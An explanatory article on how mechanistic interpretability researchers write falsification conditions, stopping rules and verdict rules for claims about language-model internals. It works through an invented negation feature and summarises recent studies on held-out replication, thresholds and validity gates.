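# Falsification Conditions and Stopping Rules in Mechanistic Interpretability

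## What mechanistic claims say and how research tests them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. Most of this work concerns language models, which turn text into numbers, pass them through a stack of layers and give a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but it is much harder to tell what they mean, because nobody wrote the procedure that the network follows. Training produced it by adjusting the network's weights until the outputs were good. Interpretability researchers try to recover this procedure and report their results as mechanistic claims, statements that a specific internal part of a model represents something or performs a step that produces a behaviour.

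Mechanistic claims can be hard to refute. Suppose a researcher finds a component that is active on sentences about banks and calls it a finance detector. When she sees that it is also active on sentences about casinos, she renames it a risk detector. No result could have counted against her, because she decided what the results meant after seeing them. One safeguard is to state a falsification condition before anyone sees the data. This is a result that would lead the researcher to give up the claim. Another is a stopping rule, which fixes in advance when to stop collecting data or when to abandon a hypothesis. Writing either one requires knowing what a mechanistic claim means and what the standard experiments can show.

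### Parts of a model and ways to test them

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. When a model reads "The door is not locked", each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers at the word "not". Single entries in that list (neurons) often have no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that they take to represent one property of the input. If the activations shift the same way whenever a text switches from English to French, the direction of that shift is a candidate feature for French, but the shift alone does not establish that the direction represents French. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature in purely geometric terms and leave its meaning to further evidence.

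A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for finding features, is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It might describe a list of 2,000 activations using 40 active features out of 16,000, including one for legal language and one for the past tense. Another SAE trained on the same model can learn a different dictionary and divide the activations differently.

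A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give the example of a group of attention heads that together identify the indirect object of a clause. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. This group helps a model finish "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

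Researchers mostly use three methods to test claims about these parts. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. For example, it might distinguish negated sentences from plain ones with 95 per cent accuracy. Ablation removes or replaces a component's activity to see whether behaviour changes. A researcher might set an attention head's output to zero and measure how much less likely the right answer becomes. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher could copy them from a run on "The door is not locked" into a run on "The door is locked", then check whether the model's answer to "Is the door locked?" changes from "yes" to "no".

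### One claim at four strengths

In an invented example, a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature, F, whose strongest activations all come from sentences like "The door is not locked" and "She never replied". When she asks the model whether the door is locked, it answers "no". She writes, "Feature F fires on negated sentences and makes the model answer no." That sentence could make any of four claims, depending on what she means.

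| Claim | What it says about feature F | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: the activations contain the information | F's activity separates negated from plain sentences | Accurate prediction on new sentences, clearly better than the same method achieves on a randomised network |
| Use: the model's output depends on the information | Deleting F makes "no" less frequent after negated sentences | An intervention, compared with an equally large but irrelevant one |
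| Role: the component performs a stated operation | F carries the negation from the sentence to the answer | Interventions for which rival accounts of F predict different results |
| Generality: the mechanism holds elsewhere | F, or a counterpart, does the same for other phrasings, seeds or models | Repetition on new inputs and models, with a prior definition of "the same mechanism" |

Decodability is the easiest claim to establish and to overrate. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues allow only the conclusion that refusal is decodable there, not that the layer computes it. For example, Radford and colleagues found a neuron selective for sentiment in a network trained to predict text, but when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it, the network could still detect and label sentiment about as well as before. Even a claim that information is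 present needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the activations of an untrained BERT language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene and show that the effect came from the information and not merely from the disturbance. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. He then tested whether the models used this cue again when explaining their answers. In the strongest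 case, a direction that recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² of 0.95) also had a large effect on the explanation stage, larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry. Many researchers would have stopped at that comparison, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue had named.

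Ablation can also mislead in the other direction, since deleting F may change nothing even if the model was using F. Hu and colleagues point out that when an attention head is removed, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

Claims about a component's role need still more evidence. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined five attention heads in the language model Qwen that seemed to handle arithmetic with clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. A classifier could read the type of task from the heads' activity, and restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. These results suggested that the leading head selects the operation, which Quirke tested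 by moving its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise when the inserted activity came from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The head carried broad context, but moving its activity did not transfer the specific operation.

Feature F has the same problem. "Makes the model answer no" could mean that F carries the negation forward, or that F pushes the output towards the word "no". If the model reads "The door is not locked" and is asked "Is the door locked?", both accounts predict that deleting F will make "no" less likely. Their predictions differ if the question becomes "Is the door unlocked?", where the right answer is "yes". If F carries the negation, deleting it should make "yes" less likely, because the model now treats the door as locked. If F only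 pushes towards "no", deleting it should make "yes" more likely.

A claim can fail to generalise even within the same model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a refusal feature that was found in activations from chat-formatted text and failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They also explain why a narrow data set hides such failures. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, no test on those data can tell a "doctor" neuron from a "male" neuron. Similarly, if every negated sentence in the researcher's sample contains "not" or "never", F may respond only to those words and not to other negations, such as "The door is unlocked" or "Nobody replied".

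Across models there is a further difficulty, which is to say what would count as finding the same thing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five kinds of correspondence: components may share a function, a position in the network, a moment of emergence during training, a relation to other components, or a location in the space of weights. He tested two of them on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine differently seeded versions of each of four small Pythia language models. The heads emerged at about the same time, near training step 1,000, while their positions varied considerably more. A claim that such heads develop on a common schedule would have fared well here, and a claim that they sit in a fixed place would have fared worse. (Trott measured where the heads attend, which he treats as necessary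 but insufficient for establishing what they do.)

### What makes a mechanistic explanation falsifiable

The demand for refutable claims is older than most of these methods. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures, and showed how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. They began with the statement that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which no result could contradict because "foundation" has no definite meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is better but still weak, since they might exist and do nothing. Predicting that ablating them lowers test accuracy provides a causal test. The strongest version predicts that the loss of accuracy will be proportional to the neuron's selectivity and will occur on the images that contain its feature.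 It also includes a rival hypothesis, that selectivity spread across many neurons matters more. Six years later, Lee and colleagues judged that mechanistic work comes closer to this standard than the heatmaps Leavitt and Morcos criticised, though many of its features still affect several behaviours at once or act inconsistently on similar inputs.

Recent authors have built falsifiability into the definition of the field. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a valid explanation has four properties. It is about the network itself and not the software around it ("model-level"), it refers to things that really exist in the network ("ontic"), it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output ("causal-mechanistic"), and it is falsifiable, which they spell out in a companion paper as yielding testable predictions.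 The companion, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose F stays silent on some negated questions. The researcher can amend her claim to "F fires on negated sentences, except in questions", but the exception makes the claim more complex and has to earn its place by fitting the data much better.

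Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation that a component performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. The last prediction matters because an account that allows any side effect rules out very little.

Together, these proposals give a workable definition in which a mechanistic explanation is falsifiable if it names a part of the model, states what that part does, and implies results that a feasible experiment could contradict. Researchers falsify the claim when they reject it because an experiment has contradicted those results. For feature F, the researcher might commit to giving up the causal half of her claim if deleting F lowers the rate of "no" answers on new negated sentences by less than five percentage points. A full verdict rule would also specify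 what to conclude from every other result.

### Why analysts have so much freedom

Experimenters in every science make choices that can tilt a result, such as which observations to exclude or whether to collect more data. Leavitt and Morcos, following the psychologists Simmons and colleagues, call these "researcher degrees of freedom". Interpretability offers more of them than most fields, partly because researchers have such full access to the network, which is also the field's greatest advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that observations are exact, experiments are perfectly reproducible, and interventions are possible at any point in the network. A biologist who dislikes a result may need months to try another preparation, whereas an interpretability researcher can often rerun an ablation at the next layer the same afternoon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes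 an AI agent that automates this process for circuit components. The agent reads the last results, writes three to five hypotheses, proposes new experiments, and repeats these steps until it decides it has seen enough to submit a final hypothesis.

The number of candidates makes this worse. If a dictionary holds 10,000 features and none of them has anything to do with negation, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level will flag about 500. A correction for multiple comparisons handles this if the researcher reports how many features she tested, but it cannot account for layers, prompts and metrics that she tried and left out of the paper.

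Researchers also usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable, and warns that findings from small sets of examples invite cherry-picking. Two groups, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid, a case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to motivate their criteria. There may not be a single right explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues that the field's own criteria need not single one out. An analyst who searches long enough can therefore expect to find an explanation that fits, but she cannot tell from the fit alone whether she has found the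 mechanism.

### Exploring, confirming and stopping

Searching is legitimate, and the researcher could not have found F without it. Exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses in the data, while confirmatory analysis tests a prediction fixed beforehand. She picked F out of thousands of features because it was active on certain negated sentences, so its activity on those sentences cannot also confirm her hypothesis. She needs held-out data, inputs that played no part in the choice. Eftekharizadeh divided his questions into a development set for building each method, a selection set for fixing the remaining choices, and a test set that he analysed once. Preregistration, a dated record of the hypotheses and decision rules, lets outsiders check that these were fixed before the confirmatory analysis.

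Stopping rules protect the confirmatory part, and the term has two senses. In the statistical sense, a stopping rule determines when to stop collecting data. If the researcher tests F on 100 sentences at a time, checks the result after each batch and stops as soon as it is significant, she is more likely to get a false positive. She could instead fix the total at 1,000 sentences or use a statistical method that accounts for the repeated checks.

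In the other sense, a stopping rule determines when to abandon a hypothesis or a method. Eftekharizadeh let himself replace a method that failed during development, but not one that failed on the test set, because replacing methods until one succeeds is itself a search, and that success is not evidence. Under such a rule, if F fails on the test sentences, the researcher reports the failure. She may then look for a better candidate, but she cannot use the same sentences to confirm it.

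## How to write a condition that can prove a claim wrong

The researcher's condition for feature F, a drop of at least five points in "no" answers, still leaves a lot undecided. She could delete F at one token or at all of them, choose sentences that favor her claim, or blame a bad result on an unlucky sample. A usable condition settles these matters before she knows which choices would help her.

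### The parts of a condition

Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits, names no author, so its rules have no authority beyond the arguments for them. The formal rule in Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, last updated in May 2026, requires a metric m, a threshold τ and a dataset D, all chosen before anyone collects evidence. The researcher must give up the claim about a circuit C if

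m(C, D) < τ.

Many statements that sound like conditions do not meet this rule. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1* gives the example "If the circuit doesn't generalize, we would revisit the claim", which specifies no measurement and commits nobody to anything. "The circuit is real unless ablation fails" is little better, because a researcher can respond to each failed ablation by adding components, and a large enough circuit will almost always pass.

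The site's own numerical condition is for a claim about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The claim is that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 is a primary cause of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. To test this, a researcher uses a search procedure to learn which part of the MLP's activity to copy, patches that part from one sentence into another, and counts how often the model's answer changes as the claim predicts. Researchers call this score interchange intervention accuracy. The claim is disconfirmed unless the score on 200 held-out prompts beats the score for a random vector by at least 0.10 in at least two of three seeds.

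This condition has eight parts. The table sets them beside a full condition for feature F.

| Part | Subject-verb agreement | Feature F |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The layer-8 MLP is a primary cause of agreement in GPT-2 Small | The model uses F when it answers "no" after a negated sentence |
| Instrument | Interchange intervention accuracy | Subtract F's contribution at every token of the sentence, then count "no" answers |
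| Data | 200 held-out prompts | 1,000 new negated sentences, a third of them without "not" or "never", each with a question whose right answer is "no" |
| Baseline | A random vector | An equal subtraction along a control feature, found by the same search with the labels "negated" and "plain" shuffled |
| Direction | Higher than the baseline | Fewer "no" answers than with the control |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 5 percentage points |
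| Seeds | At least two of three | At least two of three SAEs trained from different seeds |
| Consequence | The claim is disconfirmed | She gives up the claim that the model uses F and keeps only the claim that F separates negated from plain sentences |

The formal rule does not mention a baseline, and omitting one can make a condition useless. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* mentions a score of 0.48 for the same MLP, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what a random vector or an untrained model would score. One of the site's shorter examples of a valid condition is an interchange accuracy below 0.10 on held-out data. If random vectors scored 0.30, a component with no role in agreement could pass that test. The control for F is stricter than a random vector because Eftekharizadeh found that a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect.

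Naming the instrument in advance matters because different instruments can identify different components. When the project behind the site searched for the agreement circuit with a method based on weights and another based on causal effects, the two resulting circuits had almost no components in common. A researcher who had not named her instrument could have reported whichever circuit supported her claim.

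Using several random seeds helps guard against a result that depends on one lucky run. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes an audit tool that checks circuit explanations against a list of guidelines. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit met most of the guidelines, but it failed the checks for multiple initialisations and for ties between components during pruning, so the circuit might have been one of several equally plausible ones. Researchers should also specify what the seeds vary, because "three random seeds" in the agreement example could refer to the search procedure or to the sample of prompts. For F, the researcher trains three SAEs and reruns her original search in each, so that she does not pick F's counterparts by eye.

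The consequence row keeps her from narrowing the claim after a failure. If deleting F changes nothing, later components may have compensated for the loss, but this doesn't excuse the failure, because she knew about the possibility beforehand and could have chosen an instrument that allows for it.

Even the full condition tests only whether the model uses F, not whether F carries the negation or just pushes the output towards "no". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* calls a claim "underdetermined" when rival accounts fit the evidence about equally well. Its example is a circuit that completes code documentation, which might track variable names or copy from a fixed position. The researcher needs a second condition that uses the "Is the door unlocked?" question to distinguish the two accounts of F.

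### From an interval to a verdict

A verdict rule must cover every result, including unclear ones. D is the drop in "no" answers after deleting F minus the drop after deleting the control feature, in percentage points. For each SAE, the researcher computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for D, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The verdict is "supported" if the whole interval lies above 5, "falsified" if the whole interval lies below 5, and "inconclusive" if the interval contains 5. The claim receives the verdict that at least two SAEs share, or "inconclusive" if no two agree.

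The five points are a materiality threshold, the smallest effect she has declared large enough to matter. Some invented results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test, in which an effect is significant if its interval excludes zero.

| Interval for D | Significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | Yes | Supported |
| 2 to 9 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| −4 to 11 | No | Inconclusive |
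| −2 to 3 | No | Falsified |
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Falsified |

Intervals from −4 to 11 and from −2 to 3 are both non-significant, but only the second rules out an effect of five points. The first is compatible with an effect of eleven points, so it gives her no reason to abandon the claim. This is why *Criterion C1* excludes "not significantly different from baseline" as a condition. Anyone can get a non-significant result by using too few sentences. Mechanistic Validity likewise reserves "disconfirmed" for evidence against a claim, not a lack of evidence for it.

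However, the site's numerical example has no inconclusive verdict. It compares the measured margin directly with 0.10, so a component whose true margin is exactly 0.10 will fail about half the time because of sampling error. When it fails, it gets the same verdict as a component with no effect.

### Sample size and validity gates

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. A researcher with a verdict rule can similarly calculate the chance of each verdict under each assumption about the truth. Suppose that the claim is false because deleting F has no more effect than deleting the control, and that the two deletions lead to different answers on a fifth of the sentences. With 100 sentences, the interval for D extends about nine percentage points either side of the estimate, and the study has only a 20 per cent chance of reaching the verdict "falsified".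 With 1,000 sentences, the interval extends about three points either side, and the chance rises to 94 per cent.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, uses power analysis to recommend sample sizes for each stage of testing a mechanism, from blind prediction to intervention and transfer. In his demonstration on small recurrent networks, he rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses against preregistered thresholds, so those thresholds were at least capable of producing failures. (Testing fifteen hypotheses also calls for a correction for the number of attempts.)

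A larger sample cannot fix a faulty measurement, so the test also needs validity gates. These are requirements that the measurement or intervention must meet before the prediction can be scored. For F, the researcher could require that the unedited model answer "no" on at least 90 per cent of the negated sentences, because otherwise there is little behaviour to explain. She could also require that neither deletion lower accuracy on unrelated questions by more than two points, because a damaged model may stop saying "no" for many reasons. If either requirement fails, the result for that SAE is unscoreable. She must set both thresholds in advance so that she cannot adjust them later to discard unwelcome results.

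Cacioli (2026) preregistered such a gate in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. He studied whether the activations of six language models change more sharply between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit, than numerical distance alone would suggest. Some of his hypotheses concerned how well the models judged which of two numbers was larger. These would get no verdict if accuracy reached 99 per cent or fell to 51 per cent, because near-perfect scores and guesses leave no differences to measure. Four models scored at least 99.9 per cent and the other two performed at chance, so he declared four hypotheses "not evaluable".

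Cacioli's control test lacked a materiality threshold, so its verdict is harder to accept. He predicted that a description of the activations with an extra jump would not outperform a smooth one at 15 and 150, where numbers gain no digit. At 150, the description with the jump fitted slightly better in all six models, by 0.012 to 0.042 in rank correlation. He called these differences negligible and recorded the prediction as not falsified, but without a threshold the reader has to trust his judgement that 0.042 is small. At the real boundary of 10, he counted a difference of 0.023 in one of the Llama models as support for his main hypothesis. His broader conclusion may well hold, because the effects at 100, the boundary that 150 was meant to control for, were much larger (0.162 to 0.476).

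### A preregistered prediction that failed in reverse

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, used all of these devices in one study, published in July. Holonomy is a measure of curvature. If someone carries an arrow from the equator to the North Pole, down another meridian and back along the equator without ever turning it, the arrow ends up pointing in a new direction because the globe is curved. Richards measured a similar rotation in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. He traced tiny loops in two-dimensional planes through the activations at layer 12, using the way layer 13 responds to small changes to define lengths and angles. His measure was

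H = |θ| / A,

where θ is the rotation after one loop and A is the area that the loop encloses.

He wanted to know whether this curvature concentrates on meaningful directions. He compared "active" planes, which contained two SAE features that were active on a passage, with "mixed" planes, which contained one active and one inactive feature, and with random planes. He took 390 passages from Wikipedia and used the activation at the last token of each as a base point. At each point, he measured all three kinds of plane at two magnitudes (roughly, how far the activation extends into the plane), which gave 2,340 measurements.

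Richards required a 25 per cent increase in holonomy. Because he compared ratios, he used logarithms, so the materiality threshold was log 1.25 = 0.2231. An interval wholly above this threshold would corroborate the prediction, one wholly below would falsify it, and one containing the threshold would be inconclusive. If he could not make the comparison fairly, the verdict would be "undefined".

| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Verdict |
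|---|---|---|
| Active planes have more holonomy than mixed planes | −0.294 (−0.440 to −0.149) | Falsified |
| Greater magnitude raises holonomy | −0.094 (−0.227 to 0.039) | Falsified |
| Holonomy rises from random to mixed to active planes | None at matched magnitude | Undefined |

The active planes had about 26 per cent less holonomy than the mixed ones, with an interval from 14 to 36 per cent. Richards did not test the prediction about all three kinds of plane because the random planes had much lower magnitudes, and comparing them with the others at equal magnitude would have required extrapolation. Richards had planned for this case and compared only the active and mixed planes, whose magnitudes overlapped.

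The rule clearly falsified the main prediction, because the whole interval lies below 0.2231. But an interval from 0.05 to 0.20 would also have counted as "falsified", even though active planes would then have had more holonomy, as Richards expected. That verdict makes sense only if the prediction includes the size of the difference, so that the claim he rejected is "active planes have at least 25 per cent more holonomy".

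Richards also describes the active planes as having "materially less" holonomy, but his rule doesn't define when a decrease is material. A mirrored rule would put a second threshold at −0.2231, a 20 per cent decrease. His interval excludes zero but contains −0.2231, so the data support a reversal but don't establish whether it is materially large. He also reports a secondary model whose interval, from −0.424 to −0.235, lies entirely below the mirrored threshold. However, he had named the other analysis as the primary test, so switching now would mean choosing an analysis by its result.

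The prediction about magnitude has a similar problem. "Falsified" is the correct verdict under the rule, even though the interval includes zero, because the interval excludes increases of more than about 4 per cent. Richards also concludes that magnitude had no material effect in this design. However, the lower end of the interval, −0.227, is just past the mirrored threshold for a decrease, so he has not quite ruled out a material decrease. If he had fixed a threshold on each side beforehand, he could have reported reversals and absent effects separately. For F, the researcher could add the verdict "reversed" for an interval wholly below −5.

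Richards's sample size made the study well suited to rejecting the prediction but poorly suited to confirming it unless the effect was very large. He chose 390 base points to have 90 per cent power to detect an effect as large as the threshold. (He first estimated the variance at the wrong place in the network, but noticed the mistake and recalculated the sample size from reserved pilot data before touching the main sample.) Detecting an effect normally means excluding zero, whereas "corroborated" requires an interval wholly above the threshold of 0.2231. Judging by the width of his final interval, a true increase of exactly 25 per cent would have been inconclusive about 95 per cent of the time, and active planes would have needed about 59 per cent more holonomy for a 90 per cent chance of corroboration. If there had been no difference, the chance of "falsified" would have been about 85 per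 cent.

The cause of the reversal is still unknown. Richards built each active plane from the strongest usable pair of active features, so the result may reflect how strongly the features fire rather than what they mean. Each mixed plane also contains one active feature, so mixed planes are a poor substitute for planes without meaning. To compare planes at equal magnitude, he had to move the loops away from the real activations, by a median of 10.6 loop radii for active planes and 13.9 for mixed ones. The moved loops may therefore lie in regions where the model's activations never occur.

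He had planned to check for such unnatural regions with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the activations vary together. He could not run the check because 390 activations are too few to estimate that variation in 2,304 dimensions. He knew both numbers before the experiment, so he could have foreseen this. The weaker distance he used instead explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the holonomy gap, as did a simple regression on how far he had moved the loops.

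The most serious confound came from the instrument, which can stretch and shear directions as well as rotate them when it carries them around a loop. Differences in total distortion explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap. Richards discovered this only after the main analysis. He does not claim that meaning suppresses holonomy, and he proposes a new experiment that would match planes on activation strength, number of active features, displacement and distortion. The falsified claim therefore covers only one way of choosing planes, at one layer of one model, measured with one instrument.

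### Thresholds that a claim cannot miss

A precise threshold can't test a claim that is bound to pass it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds for a complete account of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network takes strings of brackets and outputs how deeply they nest and whether the string is still valid. McCann compared the network with a specification of the algorithm it was supposed to follow.

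| What has to match | Threshold | Reason for the threshold | Result for the first network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Divergence below 0.0001 | Disagreement at this level is noise | 0.000174 |
| Weights, after alignment | Squared error below 0.001 | Roughly one part in 100 of a typical weight | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching components | Correlation above 0.99 | No derivation | 0.9996 |
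| Predicted and measured losses from ablating components | Correlation above 0.99 | No derivation | 0.9997 |

The first network missed only the threshold for output probabilities, but it could hardly have missed the others. McCann had built the specification from the trained network, adding labels for what each part does, so the weights had to match. For the two correlations, McCann had planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, a quick approximation based on gradients. Across five networks, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.632 and 0.585. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors. McCann calls these passes trivial. A researcher can catch this problem early by trying to describe, for each threshold, a realistic result that would miss it.

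The thresholds became real tests when McCann applied them across separately trained networks. After alignment, the largest weight errors were between 0.264 and 0.298, against a limit of 0.001, and the correlations were between 0.524 and 0.694. By then the two correlation thresholds applied to the same measurement, so they count as one failure. These results were far from any reasonable cut-off and led McCann to the paper's main hypothesis, that separately trained networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

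A numerical threshold needs a rule for turning results into verdicts, especially when results fall close to it. McCann calls the first network's divergence, at 1.74 times the limit, a "near-miss", and uses the same term for a pair of networks at 1.90 times the limit. Another pair was closer to the limit, at 1.67 times, but McCann calls it "the failed pair". The limits did not allow for a "near-miss" verdict. McCann puts the sampling error of the first network's result well below 5 per cent, so a rule based on the error interval would have counted that result as a failure.

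### How to choose the number

Fixing a threshold in advance stops a researcher from moving it, but the number may still be arbitrary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis and will need to be calibrated against data. Richards gives no reason for 25 per cent, and Mechanistic Validity's agreement example gives none for 0.10.

One remedy is to work out which thresholds would have changed the verdict. Richards's main prediction fails at any positive threshold because the whole interval lies below zero, so his choice of 25 per cent did not affect that verdict. It did affect the verdict on the size of the reversal, which is inconclusive at 25 per cent but would count as material at 15 per cent.

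A researcher can also test the threshold on an explanation she knows is wrong. McCann made a decoy by altering the network's output weights so that it could no longer distinguish a nesting depth of 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. The decoy's divergence was 0.226, almost a thousand times the real network's 0.000232 on the same sample. Any cut-off between those values would have separated the two. The limit of 0.0001 was far stricter than necessary to catch an error of this kind, so missing it by a factor of 1.74 is weak evidence that the account of the algorithm is wrong.

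The threshold for F should depend on how much of the behaviour the claim is meant to explain. Suppose the unedited model answers "no" after 92 per cent of negated sentences and 8 per cent of plain ones, a gap of 84 points. A drop of five points, about 6 per cent of that gap, may be enough to show that the model uses F, but it does not justify the original claim, "Feature F makes the model answer no". To keep that wording, the researcher might require a drop of at least 42 points, half of the gap. She can estimate the gap on pilot sentences before fixing the threshold, as long as she leaves those sentences out of the test.

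## Effects that shrink or reverse on held-out data

Suppose the researcher now runs her test on new sentences. On the sentences in which she found F, deleting it lowered the rate of "no" answers by 12 points more than deleting the control feature did. On the new sentences, the difference is one point or has the opposite sign. Her verdict rule determines what happens to the claim, but it doesn't explain why the effect changed. The larger effect on the old sentences may have been due to chance, or she may have tuned her method to their wording. Some other property may have occurred alongside negation in those sentences. F may also have opposite effects in different contexts.

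### How often noise flips a sign

The noise in her estimate comes from the choice of sentences. Suppose deleting F really lowers "no" answers by two points more than deleting the control does, and the two deletions lead to different answers on a fifth of the sentences, as in the earlier power calculation. The table shows the chance that her estimate has the wrong sign for this effect and two others.

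| True effect | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% | 23% |
| 2 points | 29% | 7% |
| 5 points | 11% | Under 0.1% |

Noise also explains why effects tend to shrink. With 100 sentences, an estimate has to reach about nine points before its interval excludes zero. If the true effect is two points and she follows up only on significant results, the results she follows up will average about 11 points. A new sample will average two, although nothing about the model has changed. (Searching through many features makes this inflation worse.)

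A condition such as "the claim fails if the effect reverses" would therefore reject many weak but real effects by chance. She could instead write: "The effect has reversed if, on 1,000 new sentences, the whole 95 per cent interval for D lies below −5 in all three SAEs." If the true effect is two points, the estimate would have to be about seven standard errors too low for the interval to lie below −5 in even one SAE. If the estimate is negative but the condition is not met, she reports no reversal and applies the ordinary verdict rule.

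Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, used the same two kinds of requirement in a study of model merging, which adds the weight changes from separately fine-tuned models to one base model. Zhu computed an interval for each preregistered comparison by resampling the prompts, and also checked whether all three training seeds showed an effect in the same direction. Agreement between seeds is weak evidence on its own, because three independent seeds with no true effect will agree a quarter of the time. Seeds tested on the same prompts may agree more often, since an unrepresentative set of prompts can bias all of their results in the same direction.

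### Discovery data that mislead

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, report discovery and held-out counts side by side, so readers can see which effects changed. They studied calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. Using 1,000 discovery cases from five models, they chose a direction that encodes "minus" and the layers at which to subtract it. They fixed these choices and their thresholds for success before scoring 2,253 new cases. The table shows four of their results at the strongest level of subtraction.

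| Effect of subtracting the direction | Discovery | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants: wrong minus signs flipped | 16 of 43 (37%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Mistral, integration by parts: wrong minus signs flipped | 30 of 35 (86%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Mistral, determinants: wrong plus signs flipped | 14 of 20 (70%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Gemma, determinants: correct minus signs broken | 4 of 33 (12%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |

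The third row looks like severe shrinkage, but with so few cases a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test). Chance cannot plausibly explain the fourth row. In the discovery data alone, the edit appeared nearly harmless to Gemma's correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the correct answers in the discovery set were not a random sample, because they had selected them to help find the layers. They also report a pooled rate of 74 out of 126 (59 per cent), which describes neither batch well.

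Tuning can cause the same problem. If the researcher tries several layers, token positions and question wordings and keeps the combination with the largest D, part of her 12-point effect may depend on the phrase "Is the door...?". That part would still appear on new sentences with the same question, but not with a new question.

A confound such as the overlap between "doctor" and "male" can remain no matter how many new sentences are tested from the same source. Lee and colleagues conclude that distinguishing the two interpretations requires inputs from outside the original distribution, where the interpretations predict different results.

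She can narrow down the cause by drawing two fresh samples, one of the old kind of sentence and one of a new kind. If the effect is small in both, noise or selection probably inflated the original estimate. If it holds in the old kind and fails in the new one, the cause is more likely overfitting, a confound or a real dependence on context. If she compared the new kind only with her original 12 points, she could not tell these explanations apart.

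An effect may also appear to reverse because of a mistaken sign convention. Agarwal and colleagues scored 29 preregistered checks, of which 23 passed, and they attribute the one miss for the Qwen model to a reversed sign convention. The predicted pattern returned one layer later, but the preregistered prediction still failed. A dry run on a case with a known answer can catch this kind of mistake before the test.

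### Mechanisms that depend on context

Two opposite results can both be correct if they come from different kinds of cases. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much layer 58 of Gemma supported the sign that the model was about to write, in logits (the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities). In cases where the model wrote a plus, the layer pushed against it by 0.98 logits on average when the determinant calculation was wrong, and supported it by 2.30 when the calculation was correct. Neither interval included zero. In Llama, layer 79 supported the written sign in both kinds of calculation. These figures combine the discovery and held-out cases, so they describe the layers but don't test a prediction. Still, the wrong determinants alone would have seemed to support a claim that layer 58 always pushes towards minus.

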